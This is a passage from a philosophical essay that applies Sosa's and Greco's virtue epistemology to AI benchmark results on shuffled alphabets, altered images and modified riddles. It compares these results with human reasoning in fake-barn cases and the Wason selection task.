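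Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. One test used digit matrices, grids of numbers with an entry missing, from Webb and colleagues' original study. Models generally did better when they only had to pick the right answer from a list than when they had to produce it, and the difference was greatest for the smallest models. Lucky guesses from the list may explain part of this. But guessing can't explain the same pattern in another test, which measured the probability a model assigned to the last word of a passage. Asking the model what word came next, instead of giving it only the passage, lowered that probability more for small models than for large ones.

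By this definition, counting is an auxiliary demand only if the puzzles are meant to test something else and can't be solved without it. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, answered the preprint by denying that they require counting. To solve the puzzle about p d i c, nobody has to know that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. It is enough to understand what "next" means in the alphabet supplied, and the variant was designed to test exactly that. They also objected that code turns the puzzle into a familiar one about numbers:

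6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10; 21 22 23 24 → ?

In their published reply, Webb and colleagues accept that description but deny that it is a criticism. People also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, which Webb and colleagues regard as the basic role of analogy in problem solving. GPT-4 received only the shuffled puzzle and did the conversion itself.

Lewis and Mitchell seem to be right that one-place puzzles require no counting. It is therefore odd that GPT-4 could name the next letter almost every time but could hardly ever name the interval between two letters. The likely explanation is that the comprehension check only required GPT-4 to apply a given relation to a letter, while the interval test required it to work out the relation between two letters. An analogy takes both steps, since the solver has to find the relation in the example before applying it to the new string.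 Without code, GPT-4 could apparently apply a relation but not find one. The comparison is loose, because the comprehension check used less thoroughly shuffled alphabets and an earlier version of GPT-4.

If that is right, calling the missing ability "counting" understates its importance, since noticing how two things are related is a large part of reasoning by analogy. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, also attributes the problem to more central abilities, namely how models retrieve, abstract and re-represent what they know. Still, GPT-4 usually found the relation once it had the positions. It lacked access to the order of the letters, much as a person with good colour vision may lack the light to match two fabrics.

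Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure that counting can't explain. When they moved the blank in the digit matrices from its usual place in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. This task had no shuffled order to count through, and GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked. When the digits were replaced with symbols, GPT-4 still scored 79.2%. Its ability to complete these patterns therefore depended on the position of the blank rather than on familiar digits.

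### The model and its tool

GPT-4 solved puzzles by running code that it could not solve otherwise. Whether it deserves credit for solving them depends partly on whether the code interpreter, the program that runs the code, belongs to its seat, shape or situation.

The interpreter belongs to GPT-4's situation, where the provisional table put tools. It isn't part of the seat, because it is a separate program and the weights are the same with or without it. It isn't part of the shape either, because it isn't part of the model's own temporary state. Telling GPT-4 not to run code changes its behaviour while the interpreter is still there, but that doesn't make the interpreter part of the model, any more than telling a reader to take off her glasses makes the glasses part of her. The interpreter contributes more than good light does, however, because it does calculations that GPT-4 would otherwise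 have to do.

One of GPT-4's solutions, printed in the preprint, shows which steps it did in words and which it did with code. The puzzle was the two-place one in which q a h v becomes q a h m. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters, and the interpreter returned 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second (Python counts from zero). GPT-4 then stated in words that only the last letter had changed and that it had moved two places. It then wrote code that added two to the position of f and returned k w b t. Webb and colleagues say that GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions. That isn't quite accurate, because here the code also applied the rule, but GPT-4 had already found the rule and the interpreter only ran the code GPT-4 wrote.

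On Sosa's account, finding the rule manifests GPT-4's own competence, so GPT-4 gets full credit for it. Locating the letters manifests a joint competence of GPT-4 and the interpreter, and GPT-4 gets partial credit for specifying what to look up. Greco's account gives a less settled answer because the salient cause depends on what we ask. It is the interpreter if we ask why GPT-4 solved a puzzle that it fails without code, but it is GPT-4 if we ask why the interpreter, which can't solve any puzzle by itself, produced the right string.

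Webb and colleagues sometimes refer to "the system as a whole", which suggests treating the model and interpreter as a single agent. The interpreter would then belong to the seat of that larger agent, which would get all the credit. But the two would have to be well integrated, and GPT-4 did not always choose wisely when to run code. On the ten puzzles that asked it to extend a sequence by a two-place step, it ran code to find the interval only once, and that was the only one it got right. On the other nine it assumed a one-place step. A person who owns glasses but leaves them off for small print lacks what Sosa calls second-order competence, the ability to judge whether she is placed to succeed. GPT-4 had the same weakness, so it is more accurate to describe it as a model with a useful tool than as part of a larger agent.

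GPT-4's competence with code was also narrower than an ability to reason by analogy in any alphabet. It still reasoned by analogy, but it did so with numbers, much as someone might add in base 7 by converting to base 10. GPT-4 has memorized the order of the ordinary alphabet, so it does not need code to supply that order. Its failures in the shuffled alphabet are therefore weak grounds for denying that it reasons by analogy when it answers ijl to a familiar puzzle. The case for GPT-3, the subject of the original claim, is weaker because the reply tested only GPT-4, and GPT-3 was no longer available by the time of Lewis and Mitchell's later experiments.

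Newer models can apparently solve the puzzles without running code. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models the shuffled puzzles and mention no use of code. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of the one-place puzzles and 97.3% of the two-place puzzles. At low effort, it still solved 89.3% of the one-place puzzles. People had scored 51.5% on the two-place puzzles in the earlier experiment. If GPT-5.4 kept track of the letters itself, its success can be credited to the model alone, whereas GPT-4 needed code for that step.

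However, Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet, and Hodel and West had published one, with worked puzzles, in 2023. An alphabet that has been online for three years may be familiar to a model trained on the web. But familiarity can't have been enough for success, because another recent model, GLM-5.3, solved only 29.5% of the two-place puzzles.

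## Altered pictures and altered riddles

In the tests with number bases, chess and alphabets, the prompt described the altered condition, and researchers could check that the model had understood it. In other tests, the prompt does not mention the change, and the model has to detect it. The model receives a picture of a dog with five legs, or an old puzzle with one word replaced, and often gives the answer that would be right for an ordinary dog or the old puzzle. Such a mistake casts doubt on the model's right answers to the ordinary versions, because those answers may have come from a different ability than the one the question seemed to test.

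### Five-legged dogs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models that accept images: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They used an image generator to give 68 mammals a fifth leg and 23 birds a third leg, and rejected any picture in which the extra leg was unclear. They made similar small changes to logos, flags and game boards. Their questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", gave no hint of the usual answer.

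All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. The table gives their average accuracy on altered pictures and that of GPT-5, a newer model at the time.

| What the model had to count | The change | Five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals | One leg added | 2.12% | 4.76% |
| Parts of logos | For example, a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.13% | 14.95% |
| Stars or stripes on flags | One added or removed | 9.25% | 25.83% |
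| Pieces on a starting board | One removed or replaced | 26.25% | 84.72% |
| Rows or columns of game boards | One added or removed | 2.26% | 18.15% |
| Marks in one cell of a patterned grid | The cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 18.15% |

Vo and colleagues report that the five models averaged 17.05% overall. That figure includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, half of them unaltered, on which the models scored about 51%. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

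For the animals, 94% of the models' wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. People who had two seconds to look at each animal counted its legs almost perfectly.

When asked how many legs a dog in a picture has, a model can count them, or it can recognise a dog and recall that dogs have four. Both methods give the right answer for an ordinary dog, so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. If the picture shows a five-legged dog, counting gives five but recall still gives four. A model that answers "four" to both pictures probably didn't count the legs in either.

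The question tests whether the model can count what is in the picture, but the model may have recalled a fact about dogs instead. Recall is also a competence, and the model can have credit for it. But if the model never counted, its correct "four" was not a success at counting. In the base-9 case, a defender of GPT-4 could say that it had a narrower version of the ability being tested, namely addition in base 10. If this model doesn't count the legs of normal animals either, it would be wrong to say that it has a narrower ability to count, limited to those legs.

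The optical illusions are a good test of whether an answer depends on the picture at all. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the altered version, the two circles really are unequal, so the textbook answer is wrong. Across six such illusions, GPT-4.1 gave the textbook answer for 92% of the original pictures and 95% of the altered ones. Its high score on the originals is therefore no evidence that it was comparing sizes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception and did better on the altered illusions than on the originals.

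To test whether models failed to detect the extra leg, Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model with public weights. Its vision encoder turns a picture into numbers, which its language model uses to write an answer. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output distinguished four-legged mammals from five-legged ones 95% of the time, and one trained on the language model's last layer did so 89% of the time. Yet LLaVA-OneVision-S itself answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged animals. The information about the extra leg seems to have reached the last layer without affecting the answer.

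The classifier may have learned to detect traces of the editing that the image generator did to add the fifth leg, which weakens this evidence. Vo and colleagues avoided that problem by also using plain rectangles drawn by a program. The classifier told four rectangles from five 99% of the time, but LLaVA-OneVision-S was right only 66% of the time. The model therefore counted badly even when it had nothing familiar to recall, which makes it even less likely that it answered correctly about ordinary animals by counting.

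Telling the five main models to rely only on what was visible raised their average by less than two points. A stronger hint, which included two labelled examples and a warning that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals from 10% to 61%. This is weak evidence of a hidden ability to count, because 68 of the 91 animals had five legs and a model that answered "five" every time would have scored 75%. Moondream-2B, a far smaller model trained specifically to count, scored 74% on the animals without any hint.

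Recall doesn't explain every error. Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so no model could have recalled them from training. Yet over half of the wrong answers were the number that would have continued the pattern of the surrounding cells. The models seem to have answered from expectation instead of counting, whether the expectation came from memory or from the rest of the picture. Expectation also caused errors when GPT-4 decoded ciphers, but there it had usually decoded most of the letters.

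### A boat that only drifts

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made similar changes to word problems. Their test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of written problems and 57 pairs with pictures, all in Chinese. Each pairs a simple puzzle, usually a classic, with an altered version that looks almost the same but needs a different solution.

In one puzzle, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream from A to B in eight hours, with a current of 3 km/h. How long does it take to return? The current helps on the way down and hinders on the way back, so

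distance = (15 + 3) × 8 = 144 km, and return time = 144 ÷ (15 − 3) = 12 hours.

In the altered version, the boat spends the eight hours drifting from A to B. Only the current moves it, so

distance = 3 × 8 = 24 km, and return time = 24 ÷ (15 − 3) = 2 hours.

o1 answered 12 hours both times. Over all the written problems, its score fell from 86% on the originals to 30% on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86% to 23%.

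Mistaking the changes for typing errors explains only a small part of the drop in the models' scores. A model might assume that "drifting" in a well-known problem about sailing was meant to be "sailing", and try to help by answering the intended question. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the exact wording. o1's score on the altered problems rose to 41% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26%.

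Ambiguous wording doesn't explain the errors either, at least in the example that Yan and colleagues examined most closely. Two cars set out from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300 ÷ 130, or about 2.3, hours if they drive towards each other, but never meet if they drive away from each other. The phrase "in opposite directions" could describe either case, but o1 still got the altered problem wrong when the prompt specified that the eastern car drove east and the western car west.

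On the boat problem, o1 wrote out the calculation rather than just recalling the answer "12 hours", and its arithmetic was correct in both versions. Yan and colleagues didn't allow alterations that only changed the numbers, because they knew that models handle those well. So o1 recalled a method, which it could apply to any boat that sails down a river and back. Its answer to the original problem deserves credit as a correct use of that method, which is more credit than a model deserves for recalling that dogs have four legs.

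The doubt about o1 concerns an earlier step, working out from the description which method applies. A pupil who understands the original problem adds the boat's speed to the current's because the engine and the current both move the boat. A pupil who had only learned to add the two speeds whenever a problem mentions a boat going downstream would get the original right and the altered version wrong, as o1 did.

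o1 could evidently manage the drifting boat, however. It missed the change when the problem used "floating" or "drifting" alone, but noticed it when the problem used both words together. In that case at least, it seems to have had the ability to solve the altered problem without reliably noticing that it needed to.

### What newer models still miss

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested much newer models on easy questions. The exam, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original prompt and three close variants, which might rename the objects or change the layout of a picture but keep the same logic and difficulty. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed at least once, so the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions. They also required that at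 least three out of four people solve the original prompt in each family.

The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would be right on all sixteen tries at a family of prompts, four tries at each of its four prompts. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure.

As with long sums, some drop is inevitable over sixteen tries. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all sixteen right in about

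0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%

of families. It actually did so in 92.4%, because it tended to get a given prompt right every time or wrong every time. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original prompts. With independent errors, a person at that level would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time, and we would not normally say that she lacked the ability to count or read. A model that falls short of this standard may likewise be competent.

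Kelly and colleagues had another model classify the wrong answers. In 8% of them, the tested model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. These were less than 1% of all answers, though many of the prompts probably had no familiar version to confuse them with. Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions, made up 73% of the wrong answers.

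The families of variants also help show whether a model lacks a competence. A model that couldn't count objects, for example, should fail most of the prompts in a counting family. But failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing others in the same family. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on different prompts had been unrelated, it would have passed all sixteen tries in 77.4% of families, and it actually did so in 80.5%. For each of the top twelve models, most families with any failures had them on just one prompt. This suggests that these models usually had the competence, but with small gaps.

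Different models often failed the same prompt, so the gaps were not just random slips. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 tries at it failed. The other three prompts together had only 11 failures. Reviewers had found the variant clear and its logic unchanged. In Sosa's terms, the models probably had the seat of the competence, but something about that prompt made the situation unsuitable, much as splitting digits into tokens does in long sums.

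The top models solved nearly every family at least once in sixteen tries, which Kelly and colleagues give as another reason to think that the models seldom lack the underlying ability. This is weaker evidence than the pattern among siblings, because a model can occasionally solve problems it usually gets wrong, as one small model did with base-7 sums.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more with symbols than with pictures. The share of mathematical and algorithmic families in which it passed every try rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while the share of vision families rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Low effort, a form of poor shape, probably caused many of its failures with symbols, but most of its failures with pictures probably had some other cause.

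None of this shows which competence produced the right answers. Given a family of pictures of ordinary dogs in different poses, a model that simply recalled that dogs have four legs would be right every time and look consistent. Only a picture for which counting and recall give different answers can show which one the model used.

### Diana's choice of shots

Sosa uses the huntress Diana to explain second-order competence. Unlike an archer in a competition, who has to shoot when her turn comes, Diana can wait for a better shot. As he told Marshall, she needs both skill with the bow, which is her first-order competence, and the second-order competence to judge whether the distance, the light and her own state give her a good enough chance of hitting.

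Suppose Diana takes a long shot in bad light and hits through skill. Sosa counts the shot as apt but poorly chosen. He calls a shot fully apt only if its success also comes from her competent judgement that she was likely to hit. The review of his book *Knowing Full Well* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews defines full aptness as requiring that the aptness "derives sufficiently from the agent's assessment" of the chances. If she judges correctly that she would hit but then tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot, the shot is not fully apt, because her judgement played no part in the decision.

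RoR-Bench tested whether models would decline to answer 32 written puzzles that have no solution. o1 recognised that a puzzle was unsolvable only 14% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 3%. GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58% when the prompt told it to follow the exact wording and gave an example of another unsolvable puzzle, so it could often recognise such puzzles but seldom did without this help.

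Vo and colleagues also found that o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were overconfident in their answers to the picture questions. o4-mini's average stated confidence was 85%, but it was right 20% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7's was 98%, and it was right 16% of the time. There is less evidence about newer models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases, compared with 7% for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues didn't record how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether the models hedged more when they were wrong.

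If missing an altered condition is only a second-order failure, the model should keep its ordinary credit and lose only full aptness. Sosa's treatment of fake barns supports this. A driver in a district full of barn façades happens to look at the one real barn. Sosa holds that the driver's belief that she sees a barn is apt, because her eyesight is good and she is looking at a real barn in good light. She knows that it is a barn, but not "full well", because in that district she can't competently take for granted that things are as they appear.

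The comparison fits o1 and the sailing boat fairly well. The usual method suits that problem, and o1 applied it correctly, so its answer was apt as a use of the method. But the answer wasn't fully apt, because o1's success didn't depend on judging the method suitable. It would have used the same method for a drifting boat.

How much o1 loses also depends on what kind of belief we grant it. Sosa distinguishes a guess, in which a quiz contestant only tries to be right, from a judgement, in which someone tries to be right through competence. He concludes that a judgement is apt only if the answer it gives is fully apt. If o1's answer of 12 hours was a judgement, o1 reached the answer aptly but did not judge aptly. If o1 has only the simpler, functional kind of belief that Sosa also allows, its belief can be apt without any second-order competence.

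The fake-barn case is less helpful for understanding the five-legged dog. The driver who sees the real barn uses her eyesight to identify it, and she can't tell from the road that the other barns are façades, whereas the fifth leg is in plain view. Bad light makes legs harder to count, but a fifth leg hardly does, and conditions suited counting in both the ordinary and the altered picture. The fifth leg causes trouble only for someone who relies on what she remembers about dogs. So when a model answers "four" for the five-legged dog, it has misjudged whether the conditions suit recall. If it also relied on recall for the ordinary dog, that answer was apt as recall, though not fully apt, and it was not apt as counting.

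Most of us wouldn't count an ordinary dog's legs either; we would glance at the picture and answer "four" from memory. But we would notice a fifth leg, so our eyesight contributes to the answer even when we don't count. Relying on memory only while the dog looks normal is a modest second-order competence. Sosa allows us to assume that conditions are normal unless we have reason to doubt it, and a visible fifth leg is such a reason. A model that answers "four" whatever the picture shows may have the same memory of dogs as a person, but it lacks the person's ability to tell when not to rely on it.

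## People whose competence holds only in some conditions

People also do well in familiar conditions and badly when something changes. Most of us can work out who might be breaking a bar's drinking-age rule, but we make mistakes when a rule with the same structure is about letters and numbers. If a model should lose credit for its successes on familiar tasks because it fails on altered ones, it seems that people should too. Anyone who defends the defeat view then has to show that it would not deny people most of the credit we give them.

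### One real barn among façades

In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976), a driver named Henry sees a real barn among barn façades. Goldman observed that most of us would readily say Henry knows it is a barn until we hear about the façades. Many philosophers then deny that he knows.

Sosa (2010), in *Replies to My Critics*, holds that Henry has "animal" knowledge, which is apt belief, but lacks "reflective" knowledge, which is an apt belief that his first belief is apt. Sosa reaches the same verdict about someone who looks at a red surface in white light while a hidden jokester controls both the surface and the light. The jokester could as easily have shown her a white surface in red light, which would have looked the same. She knows that the surface is red but does not know that she knows it. We normally trust our eyesight without checking it, and Sosa regards that trust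 as competent only where there would be warning signs if something were wrong, which the jokester's victim would not have had.

Sosa later said that Henry lacks full aptness. *Hoops and Barns* (2020) presents a dilemma for this treatment: a standard strict enough to exclude Henry causes trouble in other cases, and a looser one does not exclude him.

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, denies that Henry has knowledge of any kind. He contrasts Henry with a man who mistakes a sheep-shaped object for a sheep while a real sheep stands hidden behind it. The man's ability does not lead him to the real sheep, so his belief is true only by luck. Henry does see a real barn, and he is lucky only in his surroundings. Pritchard calls this environmental luck. He accepts that Henry is right because of his eyesight, so he disagrees with Sosa much more about whether Henry knows than about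 whether the success is Henry's own.

Greco denies that Henry has the relevant ability. On his view, an ability to identify barns must suit the environment, and in this district that means distinguishing barns from façades. Bernecker (2023), in *Greco's explanatory salience contextualism revisited*, explains that in 2012 Greco gave up his earlier account, which based credit on the most salient cause. Greco now asks whether the ability contributes to true belief in a way that would regularly serve people's needs for information.

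Pritchard objects that we don't normally divide abilities so finely. A pianist has the same ability indoors and outdoors. She also keeps it in a room that could flood at any moment, even though she could not play underwater. By the same reasoning, Henry keeps his ordinary ability to spot barns. *Standard Gettier cases* (2014) adds that Greco has no good reason to deny that Henry exercises an ability while granting that people like the man with the hidden sheep do.

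According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments have found that people outside philosophy overwhelmingly attribute knowledge in fake-barn cases, as Sosa does. Pritchard therefore can't simply appeal to what seems obvious.

### Safety inside a competence

Pritchard's argument that Henry lacks knowledge depends on the safety principle, under which someone knows that p only if her true belief that p could not easily have been false. Henry's belief is unsafe because he could easily have stopped in front of a façade.

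Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, traces how Sosa first accepted a safety condition on knowledge and then dropped it. By 2007 he required safety only within a competence's own conditions. In Comesaña's reconstruction, a disposition D to form beliefs in conditions C is a competence if and only if

D, when used in C, would not easily produce a false belief.

Errors outside C don't count against the competence. Comesaña also suggests that Sosa may be willing to define the normal conditions for a disposition as those in which it yields knowledge. That would make the restriction view too easy to defend. We could call base 10 the normal condition for GPT-4's arithmetic because GPT-4 has knowledge there, and then explain that knowledge by saying that base 10 is the normal condition.

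Sosa's later scheme of seat, shape and situation led to a more detailed condition. Roughly, a person meets it if, with her seat held fixed, she would succeed whenever she tried across a specified set of combinations of shape and situation. Sosa says that his theory entails this condition. Paterson and Hirvelä, in *Need knowing and acting be SSS-Safe?*, argue that neither knowledge nor action requires it, because two competent people may succeed in different sets of combinations. One good driver might cope with snow but not with heavy city traffic, and another the reverse. Both would fail the condition if its set included snow and heavy traffic, though each drives competently at home.

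The same problem arises when we compare people with models. Some models can add two 20-digit numbers without writing out any steps, which hardly anyone can do, while a patient pupil may be better than GPT-4 at base-9 arithmetic. If we listed conditions with people in mind, we would count the pupil's advantage and ignore the model's.

Other philosophers argue that Sosa needs no separate safety condition. Pino (2025), in *Competencia, Seguridad y Situación en el Fiabilismo de Virtudes*, imagines three equally skilled basketball players who each score from long range. Anna shoots with no risk of a power cut, Bonny shoots while an electrical fault threatens the lights, and Cindy shoots just as the lights go out. Cindy is lucky to score, but Bonny's shot manifests her skill as fully as Anna's does. Pino concludes that a complete competence already includes the safety that matters, because it requires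 a suitable situation. Gómez-Alonso (2016), in *Against a Nomic Virtue Epistemology*, also defends Sosa against Pritchard, using Sosa's point that bad conditions block a competence without removing it.

Pino is probably right about Bonny's credit, but the example doesn't refute Pritchard. Bonny could still easily have missed, and Pritchard thinks knowledge requires more than a creditable success.

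### How near is base 9?

The façades stand along Henry's road, whereas a model may almost never receive a question in base 9. This difference matters in Greco's account. In one of his examples, you are on a working farm and someone asks you to fetch a shovel from the barn ahead. There are façades in the area, but you will never come across them. Greco says you know the building is a barn, because your ability is reliable in your practical environment, which depends on your interests and purposes. By this standard, a model that does a shop's accounts could know that 27 + 62 is 89, while the same model in a computer science course might not.

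Pritchard's account gives less weight to how rare base-9 questions are. In his lottery example, the odds against Lottie's ticket are enormous, so she believes it has lost. Her belief is true and extremely probable, but Pritchard denies that it is knowledge, since very little would have to change for her ticket to have won. Similarly, a base-9 question is an improbable but close possibility, because a user who asks for a sum in base 10 could have asked for it in base 9 by changing one number in the prompt.

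Arithmetic is a further difficulty for safety, because a true sum could not have been false. Pritchard discusses someone who gets 12 × 13 = 156 from a broken calculator. The person doesn't know that the answer is 156, even though that answer could never be wrong. The usual solution is to ask whether the same method could easily have given a false answer to another question. But then whether a model's answer counts as safe depends on how we describe the model's method. The method of adding columns in base 10 might be safe even if the method of answering addition questions in whatever base the user names is not, which brings back the generality problem.

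A more important difference between Henry and the model is that the model's failures in base 9 are evidence about how it produces its answers in base 10, even if no user ever asks a base-9 question. We know that Henry formed his belief by looking, and learning about the façades gives us no reason to think otherwise. Defenders of the defeat view can therefore agree with Sosa about Henry and still doubt that the model deserves credit for its correct answers in base 10.

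### Four cards and a drinking age

A better human parallel to base 9 is a card problem that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether this rule is true: "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"?

The answer is E and 7. A rule of the form "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so you need to turn the cards that might combine a vowel with an odd number. Many people choose E and 4, or E alone. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers. In Wason's early experiments, fewer than one person in ten got the problem right.

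Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) compared an abstract version of the task with one about a drinking-age law. In the second version, each card stood for a person in a bar, with their drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19.

| Part of the rule | Letters and numbers | Drinking age | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is true | E | Beer | Yes, the other side could break the rule |
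| P is false | K | Cola | No |
| Q is true | 4 | 22 years old | No |
| Q is false | 7 | 16 years old | Yes, the other side could break the rule |

About 73% of the students solved the drinking-age version, and none solved the abstract one. There are 16 ways to choose from four cards, including choosing none, so a random choice would be right about 6% of the time. That is far below 73%, so the students who checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old were clearly not guessing.

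Griggs and Cox suggested that the familiar version reminded students of their own experience with the law. Such memories are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) found that people also did much better with an abstract rule if it was about permission. People seem to be competent at checking whether someone has broken a rule about what is allowed. This competence extends well beyond drinking rules, but not to "if" statements in general.

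Some psychologists object that the two versions are different tasks, since one involves looking for someone who has broken a law and the other involves testing whether a statement is true. This resembles the suggestion that adding in base 9 is a different kind of attempt from adding in base 10. Either way, a student who solves only the drinking-age version deserves credit for knowing how to check for violations of the drinking rule. Her failure with letters and numbers is good evidence that she did not solve the drinking-age version by applying a general rule of logic.

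If the defeat view were applied evenly, then, the student would lose credit for general logical skill but keep credit for something narrower. That result is acceptable, and many psychologists drew much the same conclusion about people from the selection task.

### The same mistakes in people and models

Language models show similar content effects. The subject matter of a problem affects how well they reason about it, even when its structure stays the same. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that models, like people, did better on the selection task when the rules were realistic. Wu and colleagues also rewrote the premises of logic problems to conflict with common sense, for example by stating that corgis are reptiles and reptiles are plants. GPT-4 did worse on the rewritten problems, though models generally scored high on them, perhaps because they could swap the odd words for ordinary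 ones before reasoning.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 models on short everyday stories. Each story had a blank and two possible completions, one more likely than the other. People chose the more likely one 71% of the time. In one story, a drink or dish is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the drink or dish gets warmer or colder. 79% of people correctly chose "colder" when it was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

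Part of this difference may come from reasonable assumptions about the story. A reader might assume that nobody would mention turning on the stove unless the stew was going to be heated, and Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity in their problems. Other examples are harder to explain this way. People were twice as likely to think the table would get wet when an empty teapot was knocked over as when an empty jar was.

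Many of the problems that were hard for people were also hard for the models. Gemma 4 (12B) matched people's answers best, and its accuracy across types of problem had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. The two strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, were less like people because they made fewer mistakes. They chose the more likely completion 90% and 87% of the time, respectively.

To investigate the cause, Studdiford and Lupyan changed either a relation that mattered to the answer, such as "north" to "south", or a detail that didn't, such as a painting to a mountain. They copied internal activity from one version of each problem to the other, as Ye and colleagues had done with off-by-one sums, to find which attention heads responded to each kind of change. When they switched off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant details, Gemma's answers quickly became less like people's.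 Switching off these heads also hurt the models' accuracy more than switching off the heads that tracked the relations. Switching off the relation-tracking heads left Gemma's answers closer to people's than switching off random heads did.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models reason about everyday events largely by matching patterns. Their experiment supports this well for models, but they could not run it on people. Models learn from what people write, so they might reproduce human mistakes through different mechanisms, which makes similar errors only weak evidence of a shared cause.

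They also use the results to make the parity argument, which is that if sensitivity to content showed that models don't really reason, it would show the same about people. They find that conclusion dubious. The argument undermines any rule that denies a competence whenever an irrelevant change causes an error. On these stories, such a rule would count against people more than against DeepSeek-R1. But the argument doesn't establish that GPT-4 should be credited with addition in general. We could also treat people and models equally by describing some human competences more narrowly, as psychologists did after the selection task.

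They cite an older result that is even closer to the base-9 case. Gary Lupyan (2013) found that people who could state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones still often mistook numbers like 798 for odd. GPT-4 similarly passed most of the comprehension check for base 9 and then got most of its sums wrong. We would still credit the people in Lupyan's study with knowing that 400 is even, and it would be odd to say they never understood the rule. Misapplying a rule after passing a check on it is therefore compatible with having the competence, although GPT-4 failed too often in base 9 for slips to be an easy explanation.

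### Given enough time

One could resist the parity argument by saying that people make mistakes only when hurried or careless. Wu and colleagues similarly hypothesize that people need only enough time to succeed, but they did not test people on any of their tasks. They rely on cognitive science research suggesting that people reason with causal models of the world and can imagine what would happen if one part were different.

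Some other evidence favours the hypothesis. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971), whose work partly inspired the test with rotated drawings, asked people whether two pictures showed the same object from different angles. People took longer when the angles differed more, but they were almost always right. People also did about as well on the letter analogies in shuffled alphabets as in the ordinary one.

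Musicians often play a melody in an unfamiliar key by recalling it in its usual key and moving each note up or down. Wu and colleagues say that a model's reliance on this method could itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. Yet we give musicians credit for playing in the new key this way. They show competence both with the familiar version and at converting it, much like someone who adds in base 7 by converting to and from base 10.

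The selection task counts against the hypothesis, since people usually do it without a time limit and still fail. Studdiford and Lupyan also tested a second group of 70 people and repeated questions they had answered wrongly. A person who missed a question the first time was much more likely to miss it again, and some defended their wrong answers, which inattention and guessing don't explain.

However, pen, paper and instruction help people more than a second look does. Studdiford and Lupyan note that people often succeed at abstract tasks by drawing diagrams or following written procedures, and can recognise their mistakes on reflection. The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than Wu and colleagues make: people can adapt to many altered conditions, but for some they need tools or teaching as well as time.

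A fair comparison would give models similar help. Wu and colleagues regard the worked examples in base 9 as one way to increase GPT-4's execution budget. GPT-4 still made mistakes after sixteen examples, but many people might too, and nobody seems to have tested people under matching conditions.

### Too broad or too slight

Epistemic situationists argue that people's intellectual competences depend on circumstances far more than virtue epistemologists assume. Mark Alfano (2012) presented the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

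- Almost everyone knows quite a lot.
- Knowledge is true belief that manifests intellectual virtue.
- Most people's intellectual dispositions are not virtues, because they are highly sensitive to trivial and irrelevant features of the situation.

The evidence for the third claim includes studies in which what people believed depended partly on their mood or on whether everyone else in the room agreed. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) found that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read against the background.

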